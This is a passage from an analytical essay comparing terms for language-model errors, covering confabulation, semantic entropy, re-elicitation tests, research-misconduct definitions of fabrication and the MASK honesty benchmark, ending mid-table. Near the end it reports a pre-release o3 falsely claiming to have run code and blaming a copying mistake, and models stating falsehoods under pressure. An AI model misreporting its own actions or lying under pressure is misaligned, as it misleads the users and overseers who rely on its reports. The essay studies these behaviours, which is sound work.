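| Confabulation | Reporting a false memory without intent to deceive | ChatGPT said that a paper on an image-recognition system left out a formula that it in fact contains |

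Some of these names suggest a test. For example, if an answer is wrong because of suggestibility, the user can ask again in neutral words, which may help with error 5. Other names fit badly. A person with source amnesia once had a source, but there's no reason to think Llama 2 was trained on a particular article on detritivores and lost track of it. Berberette and colleagues themselves present the recency effect as speculation, and the nurse example isn't necessarily a false statement.

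The paper acknowledges that the names also overlap. Error 3 could be source amnesia or confabulation, while error 1 does not clearly fit either. The paper gives examples but does not test whether different readers would choose the same name for the same error, or whether choosing the right name leads to a better fix.

### Memory, gaps, checks and belief

A language model keeps information from its training and, like human memory, rebuilds an answer each time. But patients mostly confabulate about their own lives, whereas language models make many of their errors on general knowledge. Researchers found that people with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulated when asked about personal events but not when asked about general knowledge. The contrast isn't complete, because people with schizophrenia who confabulate tend to show the opposite pattern.

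The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome also confabulated when the right answer was "I don't know". Error 3 is very similar, since the assistant supplies a study even though there may be no suitable one. Error 5 is less similar, because the model has the information but one wording fails to bring it out. Some theories also attribute human confabulation to faulty retrieval, so the word can still apply.

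Errors 1 and 2 involve no gap, since the model had the right figure from the report and the right date from its training. In error 4, the model has learned the wrong thing. A model uses the same procedure, choosing likely pieces of text, whether or not it has the facts. Talk of gap-filling can obscure this by suggesting that the model switches from recall to invention when a fact is missing.

De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" in the human mind that compares a retrieved memory with other memories and with the task. Damage to this editor lets false memories through. A basic language model has no separate checking step, so its errors don't come from a broken check. De Boer and colleagues also say that systems such as ChatGPT cannot verify facts in real time, but this is no longer true of assistants that can search the web or run programs. When one of these assistants gives a false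 answer, a log can show whether it searched.

The patient also believes the false memory. People disagree about whether a language model believes anything, and a false answer alone can't settle the question. Models may also react differently when challenged. Patients usually maintain their account, whereas Bard abandoned a correct answer. Berberette and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may cause this, since it rewards answers that please users.

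Error 6 looks the most like confabulation because the assistant gives a false account of its own past, like the patient who describes a day at the office. But the patient has lost the real memory of that day. An assistant's recent actions normally remain in the text it is working from, so it has no lost memory to replace. Calling the error confabulation also rules out deception before anyone has investigated.

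### A clinical word that still humanizes

Smith and colleagues see it as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness or subjective experience. Yet they define it as producing a false memory without intending to deceive, which suggests someone who remembers and who might have had other intentions. Brender raised this doubt in the exchange with Thornton. Sui and colleagues point out that neither side offered a definition that went much beyond the clinical one. Berberette and colleagues even include "intention" in their definition for models, and then have to explain that they mean it metaphorically.

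Smith and colleagues anticipated this complaint, and reply that they do not want to humanize models and that a precise metaphor can help people reason about them. This is a fair defence of using the metaphor in a technical article, where a writer can say which parts of the comparison to take seriously. A short warning on a chatbot's screen has no room for that explanation, which is one reason to consider the non-mental words that Pantsar and Fabry prefer.

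The stigma objection could also apply to "confabulation", since it is the name of a symptom too. The word may do less harm than "hallucination" because few people outside medicine know it. NIST uses it for a software error when it warns that a confabulated summary of patient records could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Doctors also use it for a symptom, so in a memory clinic, a note about confabulation in a patient's file could refer to the software or to the patient.

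## Confabulation as a measurable kind of error

The clinical comparison gives no rule for deciding whether a particular false answer is a confabulation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed a rule that a computer can apply. They use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

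The paper's example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude from confabulation errors that stay the same from run to run, such as when a model repeats a misconception from its training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically at reasoning. They think these errors have other causes and that it is unhelpful to call them all hallucinations. Their research group at Oxford, OATML, made the same complaint in a blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), saying that "hallucination" had come to cover almost every way of being wrong.

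### How semantic entropy works

One answer can't show whether it is arbitrary, so the test asks the same question repeatedly and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The measure is called semantic entropy. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, as Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
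2. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group only if each implies the other. "G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" go together, while "G12D" starts a new group.
3. The program works out the probability *p* of each group and computes the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over all the groups.

In the standard version, *p* is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group. It works with models whose probabilities are not available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

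Suppose that six of ten answers about sotorasib say G12C and four say G12D. The discrete version gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Other invented results give:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 G12C (right) | 0 |
| 10 G12D (wrong) | 0 |
| 6 G12C, 4 G12D | 0.67 |
| 4 G12C, 6 G12D | 0.67 |
| 10 different targets | 2.30 |

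The entropy doesn't depend on which answers are right, so a developer can use the method on questions whose answers nobody has checked. But ten identical wrong answers have the same entropy as ten identical right ones, so the method can't distinguish them.

The grouping step keeps different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", from counting as a disagreement. But the grouping can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital television service was launched, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also object that the groups can depend on the order in which the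 program processes the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

### How well it predicts wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

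Each method's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy without the grouping step scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687.

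For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They divided the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over the six questions, predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

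These tests measure how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers of every kind, including consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a main category of error because semantic entropy did better than methods that can also detect other mistakes. The evidence is indirect because they did not sort the wrong answers into arbitrary and consistent ones.

Later researchers have confirmed that the method works, though its lead over simpler methods is less certain. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) retested several detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*, using another model to judge which answers were right. Most detectors had looked better when researchers judged correctness by word overlap. Semantic entropy held up comparatively well, averaging 0.76 on one model and 0.71 on another, but simple statistics about answer length did about as well or better.

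The method also takes a lot of computation, since a developer has to generate five to ten answers to check one. Kossen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state while it produces a single answer. This adds almost no computation but is less accurate than sampling. Ten answers can also miss rare alternatives. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and researchers have developed a correction.

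One recent use of entropy is to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered a multiple-choice question five times and gave D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers was 1.33 nats, above the threshold of 0.93, so the system passed the question to the larger model, which correctly chose B.

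### Errors that do not vary

When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the semantic entropy method, Farquhar warned that it would not catch consistent mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, across four models and two sets of questions, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

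This is good evidence that semantic entropy detects the kind of error Farquhar and colleagues defined and few others. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If the trend continues, confabulations as Farquhar and colleagues defined them will make up a shrinking share of all errors.

Further training can also make a model's varying answers consistent. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers from a model trained on human preferences fell into one group. With a looser way of grouping answers, the figure was 79%. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong.

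The size of the effect depends on the model. In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% to 28.5% after the additional training, but it was 5.5% in a trained Llama model and 1.0% in a trained Mistral model. Where the effect is strong, a model that used to give several wrong answers may repeat just one. The error then no longer counts as a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, even though the model has gained no information about the right answer.

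### Kim and colleagues' test

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation by whether the model can ever get the answer right. They define hallucination in general as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1998" are not hallucinations under this definition, even if a test marks them wrong. They argue that confident errors are more dangerous because nothing in them prompts the reader to check.

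They then divide hallucinations with a "re-elicitation" test, in which the tester asks the question again without adding hints. The tester can reword the question or change the instructions or sampling settings. The error is a semantic illusion if any attempt gets the right answer, and normally a confabulation if none does.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from the psychology of language. Its standard example is the question about Moses and the Ark, which people get wrong even though they know the story. De Boer and colleagues used this question to illustrate confabulation, but Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for cases where the information seems to be missing or inaccessible, which they consider closer to the clinical meaning.

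Formally, let *c*₀ be the original prompt and *V* the set of other conditions that the tester tries. Each question gets one label for each model:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Not a hallucination | The response to *c*₀ is correct |
| Semantic illusion | The response to *c*₀ is not correct, but the response to at least one condition in *V* is |
| Expressed uncertainty | No response is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty |
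| Confabulation | No response is correct, and none expresses uncertainty |

Each label applies to a model's responses to a question across different wordings, not to a single answer, so the labels don't always follow the rule about confidence. If a model first says "I don't know" but answers correctly when the question is reworded, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. If it first gives a confident false answer but admits doubt when the question is reworded, the label is expressed uncertainty, which doesn't count as a hallucination.

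To apply the test, Kim and colleagues used AI to help write 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with three instructions and five sampling settings, giving 450 variants per question. They checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average. Semantic illusions were usually fragile. The typical one produced a correct answer under only 13% of the variants with Llama 3.1 8B and 17% with Gemma 3 12B.

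The labels were fairly stable. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). In one comparison across sampling settings, Llama's answers had identical wording 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases and little or no randomness in sampling, which makes the test affordable for other researchers.

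A fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, had a much larger effect. It reduced confabulations from 36% of the labelled questions to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, going from 62% to 64%. So the models could admit uncertainty on most of the questions labelled as confabulations when instructed to.

### What other researchers count

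Kim and colleagues also audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. By their count, 32 papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and four as output that contradicts itself.

They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking a fact and misapplying a fact it has. The sample is small, but the researchers answered before they saw the new definitions.

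The distinction can affect published scores. For example, Janiak and colleagues counted refusals to answer as hallucinations when they retested the detectors. A detector can do well on such a test partly by flagging answers where the model has already said it doesn't know.

The audit also supports the complaint that researchers turn to outside information before trying simpler remedies. Kim and colleagues classified 48 of the 91 papers as needing new information or retraining to fix at least some errors, and found that 41 of those 48 had not tested whether the errors persisted when the wording changed. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since several of the 41 papers present sets of test questions and do not try to fix any errors.

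Their review of terminology is less careful, since it repeats the doubtful figure of 40.46% for researchers who prefer "fabrication".

### Fourteen methods on two models

A new set of labels is more useful if it predicts which remedies will work. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small models by current standards. The questions came from two tests of factual knowledge, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods received only the original questions, not the labels.

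Half of the methods detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. The averages for methods of this type were:

| Measure | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Hallucination score, with "I don't know" invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
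| Errors missed, with "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, with "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest difference is in correction. These methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they too had more success with semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information is often not what the model lacks.

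The difference in detection is weaker. With the standard instructions, the uncertainty methods missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. They missed an average of 50.4% of confabulations only when the labels also took into account the invitation to say "I don't know", which left just 4% of the questions as confabulations. Results also varied greatly between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

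The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which supports reporting it separately. The best signal depended on the kind of error. Signals in the wording of the output worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations. Signals from inside the model worked best for confabulations, and methods that compare several answers corrected semantic illusions best.

One objection is that the result is circular. Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an error that no change of prompt corrects, so methods based on prompting will fail to correct it. They reply that the same gap appears with methods that don't use paraphrases, but this answers only part of the objection. A question that a model never gets right in hundreds of attempts is probably harder than one it sometimes gets right, and most remedies should work less well on harder questions. The labels could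 still help a developer choose a remedy, but the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of error have different causes.

### The same word for different errors

The two papers' definitions of confabulation conflict, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. The model that names sotorasib's target correctly six times out of ten is confabulating by Farquhar and colleagues' definition when it answers wrongly, because its wrong answers depend on the random seed. Kim and colleagues treat a new seed or temperature as another way of asking, so one correct answer rules out confabulation, and they would call the error a semantic illusion.

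A stable misconception gives the reverse result. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Under Kim and colleagues' test it is usually a confabulation, because the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt. The definitions apply to three of the sample errors as follows:

| Sample error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3. A different nonexistent study on each run | Confabulation | Confabulation, if the assistant never expresses uncertainty |
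| 4. The same misconception under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation, if the assistant never expresses uncertainty |
| 5. The wrong target under one wording and the right one under another | Confabulation, if the wording counts as an irrelevant detail | Semantic illusion |

Error 3 fits both definitions because the answers are always wrong and always different. But Kim and colleagues designed their test for questions with a known right answer. If no suitable study exists, the best response is for the assistant to say it knows of none, and a tester would have to decide whether to mark this as correct or as an expression of uncertainty.

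Farquhar and colleagues' definition should cover error 5, because a change of wording seems as irrelevant as a change of seed. But their measure, semantic entropy, uses only one wording, so it is zero if the assistant gives the same wrong target every time under that wording. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing as a possible extension of the method.

The papers also treat admissions of ignorance differently. Farquhar and colleagues took high uncertainty as a sign of confabulation, and in the biography test they gave a question the maximum uncertainty score if more than half of GPT-4's answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the same answers would generally not count as hallucinations.

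Other researchers have not settled on either meaning. Li and Du follow Farquhar and colleagues in describing confabulations as arbitrary or inconsistent answers. Kossen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 *Nature* paper that defined confabulation, describe hallucinations in general as incorrect and arbitrary, so they no longer separate confabulations from other hallucinations as that paper did. A developer could read that semantic entropy detects confabulations and that existing methods struggle with them, and both statements could be true if they use the word differently.

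Semantic entropy can warn a user about an answer that nobody has checked. Kim and colleagues' test needs the right answer in advance, so it is better suited to studying a model's errors before release and deciding whether to change the prompts or supply new information.

### Lucky guesses and missing knowledge

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which conditions the tester tries. Testing more paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers the model can't reach.

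The typical semantic illusion with Llama had a correct answer under about four of the 30 paraphrases. A tester who picked ten of the 30 at random would have about an 18% chance of missing all four and recording a confabulation. Ten paraphrases may therefore be enough to compare two methods over thousands of questions, but not to diagnose a single error with confidence.

Testing more conditions brings the opposite risk. Suppose a model lacks the information to answer a question but has a one in 20 chance of guessing correctly. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40%, and it approaches certainty in several hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance may be lower. Still, one lucky guess is enough to label the error a semantic illusion, which implies that the model had the information. A stricter test could require the model to be right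 more than half the time under at least one wording.

Both papers also connect confabulation with a lack of knowledge, which they infer from the model's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say this lack causes the confabulations they study, yet a model that gives the right target six times out of ten must have some relevant information. Kim and colleagues say more cautiously that the knowledge is probably "absent or inaccessible".

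Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't access. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that came before it in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, each more than half the time.

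GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Kim and colleagues would classify some of the recall failures as semantic illusions, since a model could miss one of the four questions and answer the others correctly. But their three standard instructions all asked for only a short answer, so some of the confabulations they found might also disappear if the models could reason first.

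A model may contain a fact even if it gives a very long run of wrong answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that for 9% of their questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, although a classifier reading its internal state ranked that answer above every wrong one. Retraining a model on such a fact, as Kim and colleagues suggest for confabulations, might be unnecessary if developers could find a better way to get the model to state it.

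## Fabrication, falsification and lying: words that imply intent or knowledge

"Fabrication" is an ordinary English word that needs no clinical comparison or technical definition. It suits error 3, the nonexistent study, particularly well, and anyone can check whether it applies by searching a library catalogue. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* uses the word for citations that match no real scholarly work, and treats them as one type of hallucination. Some respondents to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' survey also suggested the word.

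"Fabrication" can also be an accusation. A scientist who fabricates a result normally knows that it is false, and it isn't obvious how much of that meaning remains when the word describes a program's output.

### Emsley's two words

Robin Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, adopted the word after ChatGPT gave incorrect references. In *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for help with a planned study of how antipsychotic drugs change the brain. ChatGPT suggested looking at the thalamus, which Emsley had not expected, and supplied five supporting references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not find three of the other four, and their identification numbers led to unrelated articles. When Emsley asked for a correction to one reference, ChatGPT apologized and gave another wrong one, then a third.

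ChatGPT also gave false answers about real papers that Emsley knew well. Emsley therefore wanted to call what the chatbot had made up "fabrications" and what it had distorted "falsifications". Emsley took the definitions from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Emsley considered "hallucination" inaccurate and too charitable.

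Emsley then conceded that "confabulations" would be a better description if one assumes there was no malicious intent. This weakens the proposal, because it implies that "fabrication" suggests malice, and Emsley offered no evidence of any. Emsley also compared ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, a clinical term for compulsive and elaborate lying, so the editorial doesn't avoid comparisons with mental illness either.

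Maleki and colleagues preferred "fact fabrication" because they thought it covered many of the same errors as "hallucination" without the negative connotations. They seem to have meant connotations of mental illness, since "fabrication" has negative connotations too, and an accusation of it can end a scientist's career. They took the term from a paper that defined it as invented, inaccurate information that is absent from the training data and clearly presented. That definition fits error 3 but not error 4, a misconception the model learned from its training text. Another paper in their review used "fabrication" for any plausible but inaccurate answer that results from statistical prediction, which would include almost every false answer a language model gives.

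### What the misconduct rule requires

The official definition of fabrication is narrower than the everyday one and doesn't mention intent. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the current rule of the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record is inaccurate. The rule applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026.

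Intent comes in at a later step, the finding of misconduct. Under eCFR's *Title 42*, the online edition of the federal code, a finding requires that the conduct depart significantly from accepted practice, that the evidence make the allegation more likely true than not, and that the misconduct "be committed intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". Honest error is not misconduct. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they are indifferent to a risk that they know about.

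Under the rule, a committee can therefore establish that the numbers in a table have no source before it decides what the researcher knew. When a person wrote the table, the lack of a source is often strong evidence that they knew the numbers were made up, because people rarely make up a table of data by accident. The same inference fails for a language model, because it generates references to nonexistent studies by the same procedure as references to real ones.

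A model can't be charged under the rule, because the rule's definition of a person covers only individuals, organizations and other legal entities. The charge falls on the researcher who uses the output. In a May 2026 reminder written with ORI, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) warned that presenting nonexistent AI-generated references as real "could constitute data fabrication".

Whether it does depends partly on what the researcher knew. To find recklessness, the Office of Research Integrity requires evidence that the researcher knew of a risk of fabrication and was indifferent to it. Ignoring accepted practice or failing to take enough care isn't sufficient. A researcher who submits a chatbot's list of references without checking it may be reckless if they knew that chatbots invent references, but may only be careless if they had never heard of the problem.

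In August 2026 ORI published guidance on generative AI that makes "fabrication" look less suitable for invented references. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, the guidance says that a made-up reference may not meet the rule's definition of fabrication, although it can still break a funder's or journal's policies. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, explains that the definition concerns data or results, and that references count when they are themselves the data, as they may be in a literature review. So the references that ChatGPT invented for Emsley's brain study might not be fabrications under the definitions Emsley cited. The word does fit them in its ordinary sense, and writers who use it that way should make clear which sense they mean.

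Writers can avoid implying intent by applying "fabrication" only to content. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and states that this implies no human-like intent to deceive by the model. A person who deliberately presents such material as genuine may be spreading disinformation. "A fabricated reference" is safer than "the assistant fabricated a reference", because the second wording makes readers wonder why the assistant did it.

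### Misinformation

Hatem and colleagues proposed the term "AI misinformation", which does not imply intent to deceive. Researchers commonly use "misinformation" for false content regardless of motive, and "disinformation" for false content that someone creates or spreads to deceive. Baydili and colleagues follow this usage and judge health claims against the best evidence available when the claims were made. The word "fabrication" does not by itself distinguish false content from false content meant to deceive.

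But "AI misinformation" doesn't distinguish a model's mistakes from falsehoods that a person asked for. In one experiment that Baydili and colleagues describe, researchers instructed five language models to give misleading answers about health, and 88 of 100 responses contained disinformation. A developer might fix this by training the models to refuse harmful instructions, but that wouldn't help with error 1, where the assistant failed to follow a harmless instruction.

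The label is also so broad that it fits every sample error except error 2, the correct licence date, so a user learns little more from it than from "false". It also tends to suggest claims that circulate in public, so it is an odd label for a wrong patient count in one doctor's private chat.

Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, that AI falsehoods need to be treated separately from human misinformation. Existing research attributes human misinformation to biased thinking, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, while Shao traces AI models' errors to flawed training data, an opaque training process and filters that miss subtle mistakes. Common remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to consider accuracy often assume that somebody meant to communicate the claim, so Shao expects them not to be enough for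 errors that nobody intended.

Shao's essay first calls AI hallucinations "a distinct form of misinformation" but concludes that they are different from misinformation. The first description follows from Shao's definition of misinformation, which covers any content that contradicts the best available evidence, including honest mistakes. Under that definition, a lack of intent can't distinguish AI errors from human misinformation, because plenty of human misinformation is unintentional too.

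The essay's opening example doesn't help much either. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. A person wrote that story, and a gullible reader could have repeated it too. Shao's argument works better for error 3, where the false claim has no human author for a fact-checker to trace.

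### Honesty and accuracy

Calling an error a "lie" is a stronger claim than calling it a "fabrication" or "misinformation", because it is a claim about whether speakers believe what they say. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, adopt a standard philosophical definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. A model that gives a wrong answer it "believes" is inaccurate but honest.

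Many tests confuse honesty with accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, mostly measures what a model knows, so a more knowledgeable model can look more honest than it is. They also criticize Anthropic for a 2023 evaluation that defined honesty as providing accurate and factual information.

MASK tries to measure honesty alone. It has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. Each is built around a simple factual statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then has three steps:

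1. The tester gives the model a "pressure prompt", a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as improving a grant proposal or a press statement.
2. The tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts there are also two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no clear belief on the matter.
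3. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them.

If *S* is the statement under pressure and *B* is the belief, the response counts as a lie when *S* ≠ *B*. Accuracy compares *B* with the facts. Some invented results show how the two scores can separate:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Accurate | Honest |
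| 11.4% | 4% | Accurate | Lie |
| 15% | 15% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| 15% | 11.4% | Inaccurate | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Different each time | 4% | No clear belief | Not counted as a lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. They list results for ten, with the share of examples containing a lie ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

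The early finding that large models readily lie under pressure no longer holds for all large models. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for the private examples, four models shared first place in October 2026 with honesty scores of about 94% to 96%, including Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning at 95.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3%, or 82.1% with extended reasoning, and the weakest models scored in the low 40s. An independent replication, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, covered seven newer models. Most fitted the old pattern, but two combined high accuracy with much more honesty than expected from their computing power.

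The score, however, is 1 minus the share of lies, so it includes truthful answers but also evasive answers and missing beliefs, which Scale Labs says make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A model with a score of 96% might therefore state its belief openly in only about two thirds of cases.

### Whether MASK measures lying

MASK tests the first condition of lying fairly directly but mostly assumes the second, intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues say they built that intent into the examples and did not check for it separately. In some examples, the user explicitly asks for disinformation. A model that complies contradicts its neutral answers, but the user isn't deceived and may be the only one who wants to deceive anyone. The model is then closer to a ghostwriter than a liar. The replication's author plans further work to separate deception from obedience and role-play.

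To check their labels, Ren and colleagues sent GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure and asked about its previous statement. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases the test had marked as clearly honest or dishonest. This suggests the scoring is sound, since a model can identify that its statement contradicted its neutral answer. It is weaker evidence of intent, because identifying a falsehood afterwards doesn't show why the model produced it.

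Ren and colleagues define a model's beliefs by the answers it gives consistently, and accept that a model could not lie unless it had beliefs in some sense. A reader who rejects their definition can still use the results as a measure of how often pressure makes a model contradict itself.

The six sample errors don't involve pressure, but a similar comparison of statements and beliefs separates most of them:

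| Sample error | Is the content made up? | Likely result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 34 patients instead of 24 | No, the assistant changed a real figure | Contradiction, but perhaps only a slip |
| 2. Correct licence date missing from the report | No | Agreement |
| 3. A different nonexistent study on each run | Yes | No consistent belief |
| 4. The same misconception under every wording | No, if it comes from the training text | Agreement, so honest but inaccurate |
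| 5. Wrong drug target under one wording | Unclear | Probably no consistent belief |
| 6. Claim to have rerun the statistics | Yes | Contradiction, if the assistant answers "no" when asked neutrally |

Error 3 is the clearest case of fabricated content, but it isn't a lie by this test. Error 1 shows why a contradiction isn't enough to show that the assistant lied. The assistant wrote 34, but if the user asked how many patients improved, it would probably look at the report and answer 24. That wouldn't mean it wrote 34 to mislead anyone, just as a person who miscopies a number may give the right one when asked to check.

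### False reports of completed work

Error 6 is the best candidate for a lie among the sample errors, because the assistant misreports its own action and may still have the log that contradicts it. MASK doesn't test such reports directly. Its closest examples give the model some facts in its instructions and then pressure it to say something else.

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, often claimed to have run programs when it had no tool for running them. In one conversation, o3 gave a number that it said was prime and claimed to have tested it with code. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. It also claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

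A person who did this would almost certainly be lying, but Transluce considered other explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage confident guesses. A model that often used a coding tool during training may also continue to describe using one when it has none. And when a user asked o3 how it had reached an earlier answer, o3 no longer had access to its private reasoning from that turn.

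The last explanation applies to only some of the false reports. An invented account of lost reasoning resembles clinical confabulation because it fills a real gap in memory. The explanation doesn't cover the first claim to have run a program, since the model didn't need to remember anything and only had to take account of the tools it had been given.

OpenAI later classified such reports as deception. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 uses the word for responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, which it says can happen for various reasons. By OpenAI's count, 4.8% of o3's responses in realistic conversations were deceptive in this sense, compared with 2.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. A monitor can look for such a mismatch between the response and what the model did or reasoned. The definition doesn't require proof of intent, so these figures aren't rates of lying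 as Ren and colleagues define it.

### From "fabricated" to "lied"

Each stronger description of error 6 needs more evidence than the one before:

| Description | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| False | The log contains no rerun |
| Fabricated | The claim also has no other origin, such as an analysis in the trial report that the assistant mistook for its own |
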